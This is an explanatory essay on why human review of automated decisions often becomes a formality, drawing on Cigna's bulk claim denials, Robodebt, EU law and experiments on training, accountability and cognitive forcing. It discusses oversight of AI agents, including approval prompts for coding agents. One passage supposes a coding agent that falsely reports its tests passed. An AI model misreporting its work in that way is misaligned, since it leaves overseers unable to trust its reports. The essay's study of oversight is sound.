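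The case for asking a person is strongest when a mistake would do serious harm or be impossible to undo. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would make 8 requests in 1,000 actions. Mitchell and colleagues would probably welcome this design, and it needn't conflict with Brandwine's objection to repetitive approval. However, the system would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and the tester study offers no evidence about how carefully people would read requests they saw only a few times a day.

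## When does an organisation's human review become a rubber stamp?

An organisation's review becomes a rubber stamp when reviewers lack the time, information or authority to change a decision, or when they face personal consequences for changing it but none for agreeing with it. Their state of mind may then hardly matter. A clerk who has a few seconds per case and no access to the file would miss most errors even if she were fully alert and distrusted the software.

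### Time, information, authority and incentives

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as aiming to treat the affected people fairly.

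Staff can have the formal power to override software and still rarely use it, as happened in Poland's public employment service. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change it. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon reported that advisers changed fewer than 1 in 100 results.

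Incentives can have the same effect without any ban. Suppose a benefits officer has to write a 15-minute justification whenever she overrides the software, while agreeing takes one click. If a wrong approval comes to light, dealing with it takes her 100 minutes, but only one in 20 does. Even when she is certain the software is wrong, agreeing takes her an average of 5 minutes and overriding takes 15. Better training in spotting errors wouldn't change this. If both choices required the same 15-minute note, overriding would take 15 minutes and agreeing an average of 20, though the extra notes would slow down the work.

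A conscientious officer may override the system anyway, but her employer is then relying on her to act against her own interests. Reviewers may also share the employer's priorities. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre that included experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. The professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

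### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected claims. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compared claims with the company's list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justified each one. If the codes didn't match, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many US states require such a review before an insurer can reject a claim on medical grounds.

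According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have left her about 10 seconds for each if she had done nothing else during normal working hours. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared.

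The savings depended on avoiding a real review. In a conventional denial, a nurse and then a doctor examined the claim, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. The saving was about $135 per claim, less than a conventional denial would have cost.

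Cigna replied that ProPublica's story was full of errors. It said PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and that the denials made up less than 1% of all claims. It added that the patients had already been treated, their doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and most patients would owe nothing extra. Cigna also said its medical directors had no incentive to deny claims. According to the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company said a physician individually reviewed mismatched claims, at most 50 at a time.

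Most of Cigna's reply concerns how much harm the system did, rather than whether doctors reviewed anything. The 94% covers claims that the software paid without a doctor. Cigna doesn't give the share of mismatched claims that doctors decided to pay, which would be more useful. The limit of 50 is compatible with the former doctor's account of clearing 50 in 10 seconds.

If the records are accurate, these doctors should not be called biased. Automation bias requires contrary evidence that the reviewer could have checked, and nobody can weigh a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. A doctor could perhaps have opened some files, but not one for every claim at that volume.

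Many of the denials may have followed Cigna's published policies, but the lack of review made wrong ones hard to find. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would have learned little about its errors from appeals.

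Patients sued Cigna in 2023, saying their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

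At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish what Cigna's doctors had done. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx after Cigna presented evidence that the system had not handled their cases. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and a trial was scheduled for 30 November 2027. A second class action was under way in Connecticut.

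### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the main fault was the rule staff had to apply. The government launched the scheme in 2015 to find people it had overpaid in benefits. A person's benefit depended on their income each fortnight, but the software often had only their annual income from the tax office, so it spread that evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including those in which she earned nothing, so the calculation would show a debt she didn't owe. A reviewer would have needed her payslips to find the mistake, and the scheme left it largely to recipients to supply them.

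Accounts differ on how much power staff had. The EDPS says they were formally responsible for checking debt notices and could in theory override them, but worked under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. But a parliamentary inquiry quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2022) cited the case of a woman with a brain injury as evidence that employees could not override automated processes. The agency had noted on her record that it should pause debt collection while a tribunal reviewed her case. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called the automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Both accounts could be right about different staff or different stages of the process.

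Staff with time and authority could have prevented many individual injustices under Robodebt, but they could not have made the scheme lawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says the Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income. A diligent employee who checked only whether the software had averaged income correctly would have approved unlawful debts. Automation bias is therefore a poor explanation for Robodebt, even if some employees trusted the software too much.

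Officials defended the scheme in early 2017 by saying the first letters were requests for information, not demands for money. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020, the government cancelled the debts based on averaging and settled a class action, and the prime minister apologised. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

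AAP also quotes the government as promising to put "the 'human' back into human services" by creating thousands of permanent jobs. More staff would help people get errors corrected, but wouldn't expose a bad rule that staff were told to follow. The Robodebt Royal Commission's call for agencies to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts addresses that problem more directly. The Commission also recommended specific checks by people, such as having staff contact a benefit recipient before removing a note that the person is vulnerable, instead of letting the note expire automatically.

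### Operators who absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can protect a technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. After a failure, people blame the nearest operator, who had only limited control, and pay less attention to the designers and managers who created the situation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447.

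A nominal reviewer is easy to blame because her name is on the decision. A doctor had signed Van Terheyden's denial letter, and its vague wording made him suspect that she had been careless. The records suggest that she was working as Cigna intended. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

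The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument only in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber's decisions contributed to the crash, but the operator, unlike someone with no real chance to intervene, could probably have prevented it by watching the road.

Blame can also reach senior people. In 2024, years after the Robodebt scheme ended, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached their code of conduct over it. The EDPS recommends that investigators look for organisational causes from the start. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle.

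### Should the law keep requiring human oversight?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they have two main problems. First, people cannot provide the oversight the policies demand. Second, the requirement legitimises flawed or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The agency then has less reason to fix the algorithm, or to ask whether it should use one at all.

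The experiments described earlier support much of Green's first claim, but "unable" is too strong, because reviewers often catch some errors and, in easy tasks, most of them. His second claim is harder to test because it depends on what an agency would have done without an oversight rule. The EDPS gives a suggestive example from medicine. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and its suppliers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, although many lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. This shows a company relying too much on reviewers, but not that a legal requirement caused it to do so.

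Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the system. This would have suited Robodebt, because outsiders could have challenged income averaging before anyone received a debt notice. But it would be slow and costly for agencies' many minor tools.

The Cigna lawsuit is a good argument for keeping requirements for human review. The patients could challenge the bulk denials partly because their plans promised a decision by a doctor. Without such a promise or law, Cigna could have openly let the software reject the claims, and the patients would have lost that ground for complaint. Courts can still enforce a rule that organisations sometimes evade. A reviewer with real authority can also consider facts that the software's designers never anticipated, such as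 why someone's income stopped halfway through the year.

Green could accept most of this, since he objects mainly to treating human oversight as a safeguard without evidence that it works. The remaining disagreement is largely about who bears the burden of proof. His proposal requires the agency to show beforehand that its oversight works, whereas patients in the Cigna case have to show afterwards that it didn't.

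### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can give organisations a reason to add a reviewer in name only. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if those decisions are based "solely" on automated processing. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the affected person can still ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. An organisation might try to avoid these rules by having an employee sign each decision.

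Guidance from European data protection authorities requires human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic.

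The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated it.

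The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. But the ruling didn't specify how much independent thought a loan officer must give to an application, so national courts still have to judge when a lender draws strongly on a score. The EDPS, which says it isn't interpreting the law, suggests that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should, as a precaution, treat the system as though it were making the decisions alone.

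The EU's AI Act sets out duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

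These duties cover most of the conditions that were missing at Cigna and in Robodebt, but neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Asking people to remain aware of automation bias is also a weak protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

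### How to tell a review from a formality

An external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about whether the officers exercised independent judgment. It does, but a high approval rate, like the one for Claude Code's prompts, isn't enough to show whether reviewers are exercising judgment. If 97% of a system's outputs are right, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them.

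The table shows three imaginary reviewers who each approve 9,700 of 10,000 outputs.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Errors caught | Rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 300 | 300 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 300 | 9 | 291 | 3% | 3% |
| Catches only obvious errors | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 30% | 100% |

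An auditor who checks only rejections would identify the reviewer who rejects at random but miss the one who catches only obvious errors, because all 300 of her rejections were right. To find her, the auditor also has to check approvals. About 7% of hers were wrong, so an independent check of 100 would turn up about seven errors.

That method stops working when errors are very rare, because a sample of 100 approvals will probably contain none. The organisation can then place known faults, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many the reviewer rejects. A small number of seeded errors gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer rejects 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the share she would catch in the long run is about 49% to 94%. If she rejects 40 of 50, it narrows to about 67% to 89%. The seeded errors should be as hard to spot as real ones, and infrequent enough that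 she doesn't start expecting them.

Time per case is easier to measure. A very short time can show that no review took place, as in the Cigna records, but a long time doesn't prove that one did, because people can look at evidence without taking it in. Still, the students who caught the error in Manzey's space-capsule experiment had slowed down to do so, which suggests that an auditor could check whether reviewers spend longer on difficult cases than on easy ones.

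Reviewers may also reject errors planted to test them but let real ones through. Nobody is likely to complain when a reviewer rejects a planted error, but her manager may object when she reverses a real decision. An auditor should therefore check how many overrides managers later cancelled and what reviewers had to do to override a decision.

All of these measures also depend on who decides which outputs are wrong. If Robodebt's managers had planted arithmetic errors to test their staff, the staff might have caught every one and still approved unlawful debts. An audit would have needed to compare the debts with people's payslips and with the law.

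## Do training, accountability or a second person help?

Training helps when it lets people experience a machine's failures, but it mostly protects against the kind of failure they have experienced. Warnings and instructions to verify help less. Holding students accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced their errors, but a similar demand made no clear difference to airline pilots. Adding a second person who watched the same display made no detectable difference.

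### Warnings and orders to verify

The students in Skitka's and Manzey's experiments had all been warned that their aids could fail, yet many still followed wrong advice. Neither experiment had an unwarned group, so they cannot show whether the warnings prevented some errors.

Skitka's NASA report describes another experiment, which compared different instructions to crews about checking an automated aid. Forty-eight students working alone and 48 pairs each flew four simulated flights. Their aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. A third of these one- and two-person crews were told that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and another third were told that they must. The rest were also told that they must, and were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction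 from the aid.

| What the crew learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could verify | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must verify | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must verify, and why people fail to | 2.59 (43%) |

Neither displaying "Verify" nor ordering participants to verify had a significant effect. Skitka reports that the briefing about bias worked better than both the ordinary instructions and the order to verify. Its advantage over the ordinary instructions looks real, but its advantage over the order to verify, about 0.7 errors, could plausibly be due to chance because scores varied so much within each group.

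Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because a wrong instruction can make people suspicious. When the aid gives no alert, nothing reminds them of the briefing, and they have to keep watching the gauges unprompted.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 journal article reports these same results, so it isn't an independent replication. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This experiment is compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, because students who had heard about the bias still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Wrong advice also misled the physicians in Qazi's study, who had been trained in AI.

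A briefing takes little effort, so even a partial reduction may be worthwhile. But these students flew immediately after the briefing, so the experiment can't show whether they would have remembered it a month later.

### Experiencing failures in training

In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether seeing an automated aid make mistakes works better than only being told that it can. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. All of them were told that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked more of the relevant evidence before accepting a diagnosis.

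The researchers did not report that this training reduced commission errors, but with so few participants, they could have detected only a large reduction. They found that people who made commission errors had generally checked less, which is a reason to expect more checking to help.

Two later experiments with versions of the space-capsule simulation give a clearer answer. The first, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), trained engineering students with a diagnostic aid. The aid's diagnoses were always correct during training, but for half of the students it failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults. The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and gave a wrong diagnosis.

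*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports the second experiment, in which the researchers stopped and questioned 88 students after a wrong diagnosis. For half of them, it was the second wrong diagnosis of the session. Everyone in both experiments had heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

| Failure that some students had already experienced | Failure in the test | Errors without that experience | Errors with it |
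|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed alarms | Wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | 20% | 5% |

Experience with missed alarms made students check the system more when everything seemed normal, with about 19 requests for information a minute compared with 14, but it did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more. Bahner and colleagues note that students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more when the aid was silent.

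Training needs to cover each important way the machine can fail. A developer who has seen a coding agent propose a harmful command may become more careful about commands, but still believe the agent when it wrongly reports that its tests passed.

Students who had not experienced a missed alarm in training learned quickly from the first one at work. Their omission error rate fell from 80% at the first missed alarm to 22% at the second, close to the trained group's 18%. The main benefit of the training was that students could learn this lesson before the first real failure, which matters little if that failure is harmless but a great deal if it could cause a crash.

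In the 2010 experiment, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the evidence they needed to verify later diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses but never reached the other group's level.

These are the best results for any kind of training here, but they come from small groups. The 20% was nine students out of 44, and the 5% was two out of 44. The students also took the test within hours of the earlier failure. Someone who trains in January and sees no failures until November has much longer to learn that checking rarely finds anything, so an employer would probably need to repeat the training.

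### Making people answer for their decisions

Being accountable means expecting to explain one's decisions to someone. In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what students were accountable for. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only one other published experiment on accountability in supervisory control, Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. In it, 52 students did a simulated combat search with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. According to Wilkins, accountability reduced errors in that experiment too.

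The main contrary evidence comes from the pilots who faced the false engine fire. Mosier and colleagues made some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already answer for their flying throughout their careers. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. But that difference came from an analysis done afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

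Accountability for accuracy gives people a specific reason to check the evidence, because checking is the best way to prepare a defence of their decision. Accountability for overall performance may not give them that reason, because performance also includes speed and output. This difference hardly mattered in Skitka's simulator, where responding correctly to events was a large part of performing well. But a claims reviewer whose manager counts completed cases could improve her measured performance by checking less.

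The effect of accountability also depends on whom people answer to. Philip Tetlock found in 1983 that people who expected to justify their judgments gave less weight to the first information they received, so accountability could reduce anchoring on a machine's advice. But in another experiment, people who expected to face someone with a different opinion sometimes moved towards that person's view instead of thinking harder. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability usually helps most when people know about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks.

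Employees usually know what their manager wants, and Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating someone else's preferences can make decisions worse. If a bank's auditors treat agreement with the software as the safe choice, holding a loan officer accountable to them may make him follow the software more often. Accountability would work better if he had to explain some of his approvals as well as his rejections to someone who judged them on the evidence and had no stake in how many loans he processed.

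Wilkins also tested whether accountability works when nobody in authority is present. Forty people played a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the others believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, including both players' scores, but not on how prepared people felt to justify their decisions. Telling the second group that their data didn't matter may have made them try less, so the differences don't necessarily show that expecting an interview made anyone try harder. How long the effect of accountability lasts is still unknown, and it could fade quickly if the promised interviews never happen.

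### Adding a second person

A second person should help a great deal if the two people make their mistakes independently. In Skitka's crew experiment, the average crew missed about 31% of the events that the aid did not announce. If each member of a pair missed 31% independently, both would miss only

0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 10%

Pairs did not miss significantly fewer of these events than individuals, and they did not follow significantly fewer wrong instructions. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would probably have detected a fall as large as the one from 31% to 10%, but it could have failed to detect a modest improvement.

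One student in each pair flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays but also had 75 multiplication problems to do, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. This makes the result more relevant to cockpits than to workplaces where the second person only checks. A parallel NASA study with professional pilots found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

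Two people who see the same display can easily make the same mistake. Suppose two pharmacists each miss 30% of misfilled vials. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9%. But suppose that the software's green mark misleads both of them on 20% of the misfilled vials, and that each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each pharmacist still misses 30%, but the share that both miss is now

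0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² ≈ 21%

The second pharmacist doubles the work of checking but reduces misses by less than a third. Similarly, the captain's visits to the bridge of the Royal Majesty did little good because he checked the ship's position against plots that all came from the faulty GPS. A colleague who read the Loran-C receiver instead would have been a much better second check.

People may also put in less effort when they know someone else is doing the same check. If each pharmacist relies on the other to open the photograph, two people could catch fewer errors than one. Still, a colleague can help in ways Skitka's experiment didn't test. The operator in the Tempe crash might have found it harder to watch television with someone sitting next to her, even if that person was no better at spotting pedestrians.

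### Breaks, rotation and manual practice

Rest breaks have been studied the longest of these remedies. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break, so breaks can reverse the decline in detection during a watch, but they can't make people better than they were at the start. Testers in Anthropic's study of coding agents approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so breaks alone could not have made them reliable. Someone who has learned not to expect errors may also return from a break still not expecting them.

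In other untested proposals, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who oversee AI agents alternate between doing a task with AI and without it, and that anyone who misses a seeded error take a break or be retrained. They say one advantage of scheduled measures is that these don't depend on the supervisor's judgment at the time. That seems right, since a tired person may not notice that she needs a rest.

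In laboratory experiments, people monitored better after temporarily taking back an automated task, which gives some support for rotating between automated and manual work. However, rotating staff between jobs can interrupt situation awareness. If a new supervisor needs 15 minutes to understand what an agent has been doing, changing supervisors every half hour would leave someone catching up half the time. Rotation suits separate cases, such as vials or X-rays, better than a long process that someone has to follow from the beginning.

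Required manual practice is meant to protect skill rather than attention. Casner's study of airline pilots suggests that people should practise making decisions as well as doing the physical task. But the study did not compare pilots who had to practise with pilots who didn't, so it can't show how much practice is enough.

Practising without AI on real cases can also mean missing problems that AI would have helped find. If AI raises the share of colonoscopy patients with a detected growth by 9 percentage points, a clinic that turned it off for one colonoscopy in ten would find growths in about 9 fewer patients per 1,000. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations, though they couldn't practise moving the camera that way.

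Supervisors may also want other changes to their jobs. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted clearer responsibilities, more insight into how the AI graded, a more meaningful part in the work and contact with other supervisors. These changes might keep people motivated, but the researchers collected opinions and designs and did not test whether the changes help people catch more errors.

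### Patriot and AEGIS

Military doctrine and training can shape for years how people rely on a machine, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system with the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify a threat and fire without a person's approval, although a person can stop them. The Army and the Navy taught their crews to use these similar abilities differently.

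Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, noting that crews have very little time to decide when facing ballistic missiles. Training relied on rote drills, and the system had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. According to Kahn and colleagues, operators became biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified target.

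The Navy gave people a larger role in its AEGIS system. Several trained sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friends from enemies might be malfunctioning.

This approach did not prevent errors either. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues say that AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and the crew had received warnings of an attack. Giving people more control also didn't necessarily make them slower to fire. The 1991 manual told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct identification response.

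The comparison makes it plausible that doctrine and training affected how much crews relied on their systems, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment. The Army and Navy differed in many other ways, including their missions, crews and the threats they faced, and the accidents happened 15 years apart. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed Patriot's displays, software and protocols, so changing the training alone might not have saved the aircraft.

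Comparing famous disasters also leaves out the occasions when each approach worked. Two wrong engagements in 5,000 would be a far better record than one in 50, but Kahn and colleagues don't give the totals. A stronger test would randomly assign crews to the two kinds of training, put them through the same simulated attacks, and count the friendly aircraft they shot down and the enemy missiles they let through.

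## Which changes to the task or display help?

The design changes with the best results make a machine's mistakes easier to see. In one small test, people stopped accepting any wrong answers once the display marked where the machine had gone wrong. Making people think before they can accept advice has had mixed results, and it did not help physicians in a trial published in November 2026. When the machine is right, nearly every remedy also either slows people down or leads them to reject more good advice.

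### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice, for example by recording their own answer first. Doctors already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether cognitive forcing would reduce overreliance on AI.

In this online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options, then chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered a suggestion with an explanation, but it failed to identify the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Two designs showed the suggestion immediately. Three others used cognitive forcing, which required people to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request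 it, depending on the design.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | does not apply | 64% | 48% |

Seeing the AI's advice made people less accurate on the meals it got wrong, and forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. They would still have done much better on those meals without the AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment provides no evidence that recording an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

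Forcing did not raise accuracy across all meals, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. On those rough figures, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would prevent about one mistake per 100 meals and cause about five. That could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice.

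The evidence that people disliked forcing is weaker. They rated it as more complex, but their slightly lower ratings for trust and preference could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues infer a trade-off mainly from the finding that people who liked and trusted the design they used more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation would also appear if some people trusted the AI for other reasons and therefore followed it more.

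Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who said they enjoyed hard thinking chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. Everyone else improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the right ingredient, so it is unclear how much enjoying hard thinking matters.

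### The heart-sound trial

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes the main results of a November 2026 trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine). Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last stage, they also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

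The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly. Yet in the last stage, a physician could be right only by rejecting the AI's answer, so the group must have rejected at least 58% of its answers. Many evidently overruled the AI case by case without concluding that it had broken down.

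One group formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer, which did not improve performance. In the last stage, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The two figures average about 58%, which suggests groups of roughly 24 physicians each. With groups that small, the 13-point gap could be due to chance, and the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that making people form their own view first does harm, but it does not support relying on this method when a system fails.

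The trial covered a single skill, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. The AI failed far more abruptly than most systems. The mismatched cues may have confused the physicians regardless of the AI's advice, so its wrong answers may not explain all of the drop in accuracy. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

### Why forcing helps in some experiments and not others

Recording an answer first helps only if the answer is good enough to reveal the machine's mistakes. Suppose each heart sound has two possible labels and a physician's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows how often the physician and the AI would disagree.

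| Physician's accuracy alone | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 50% of the time | AI never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 42% | 50% | 60% |

The stronger physician would see disagreements with the AI rise fivefold. The weaker one already disagreed with it on 42% of sounds when it was working well, so she could easily miss the change or blame herself for it. The physicians in the trial may have been more like the weaker one. They were right 81% of the time at the start, and would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every answer from the AI.

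People also give up their first answers, especially when they are unsure of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, published in 2026, examined 206 cases in which 27 people's initial answers differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that forcing does little to protect someone who is mostly guessing.

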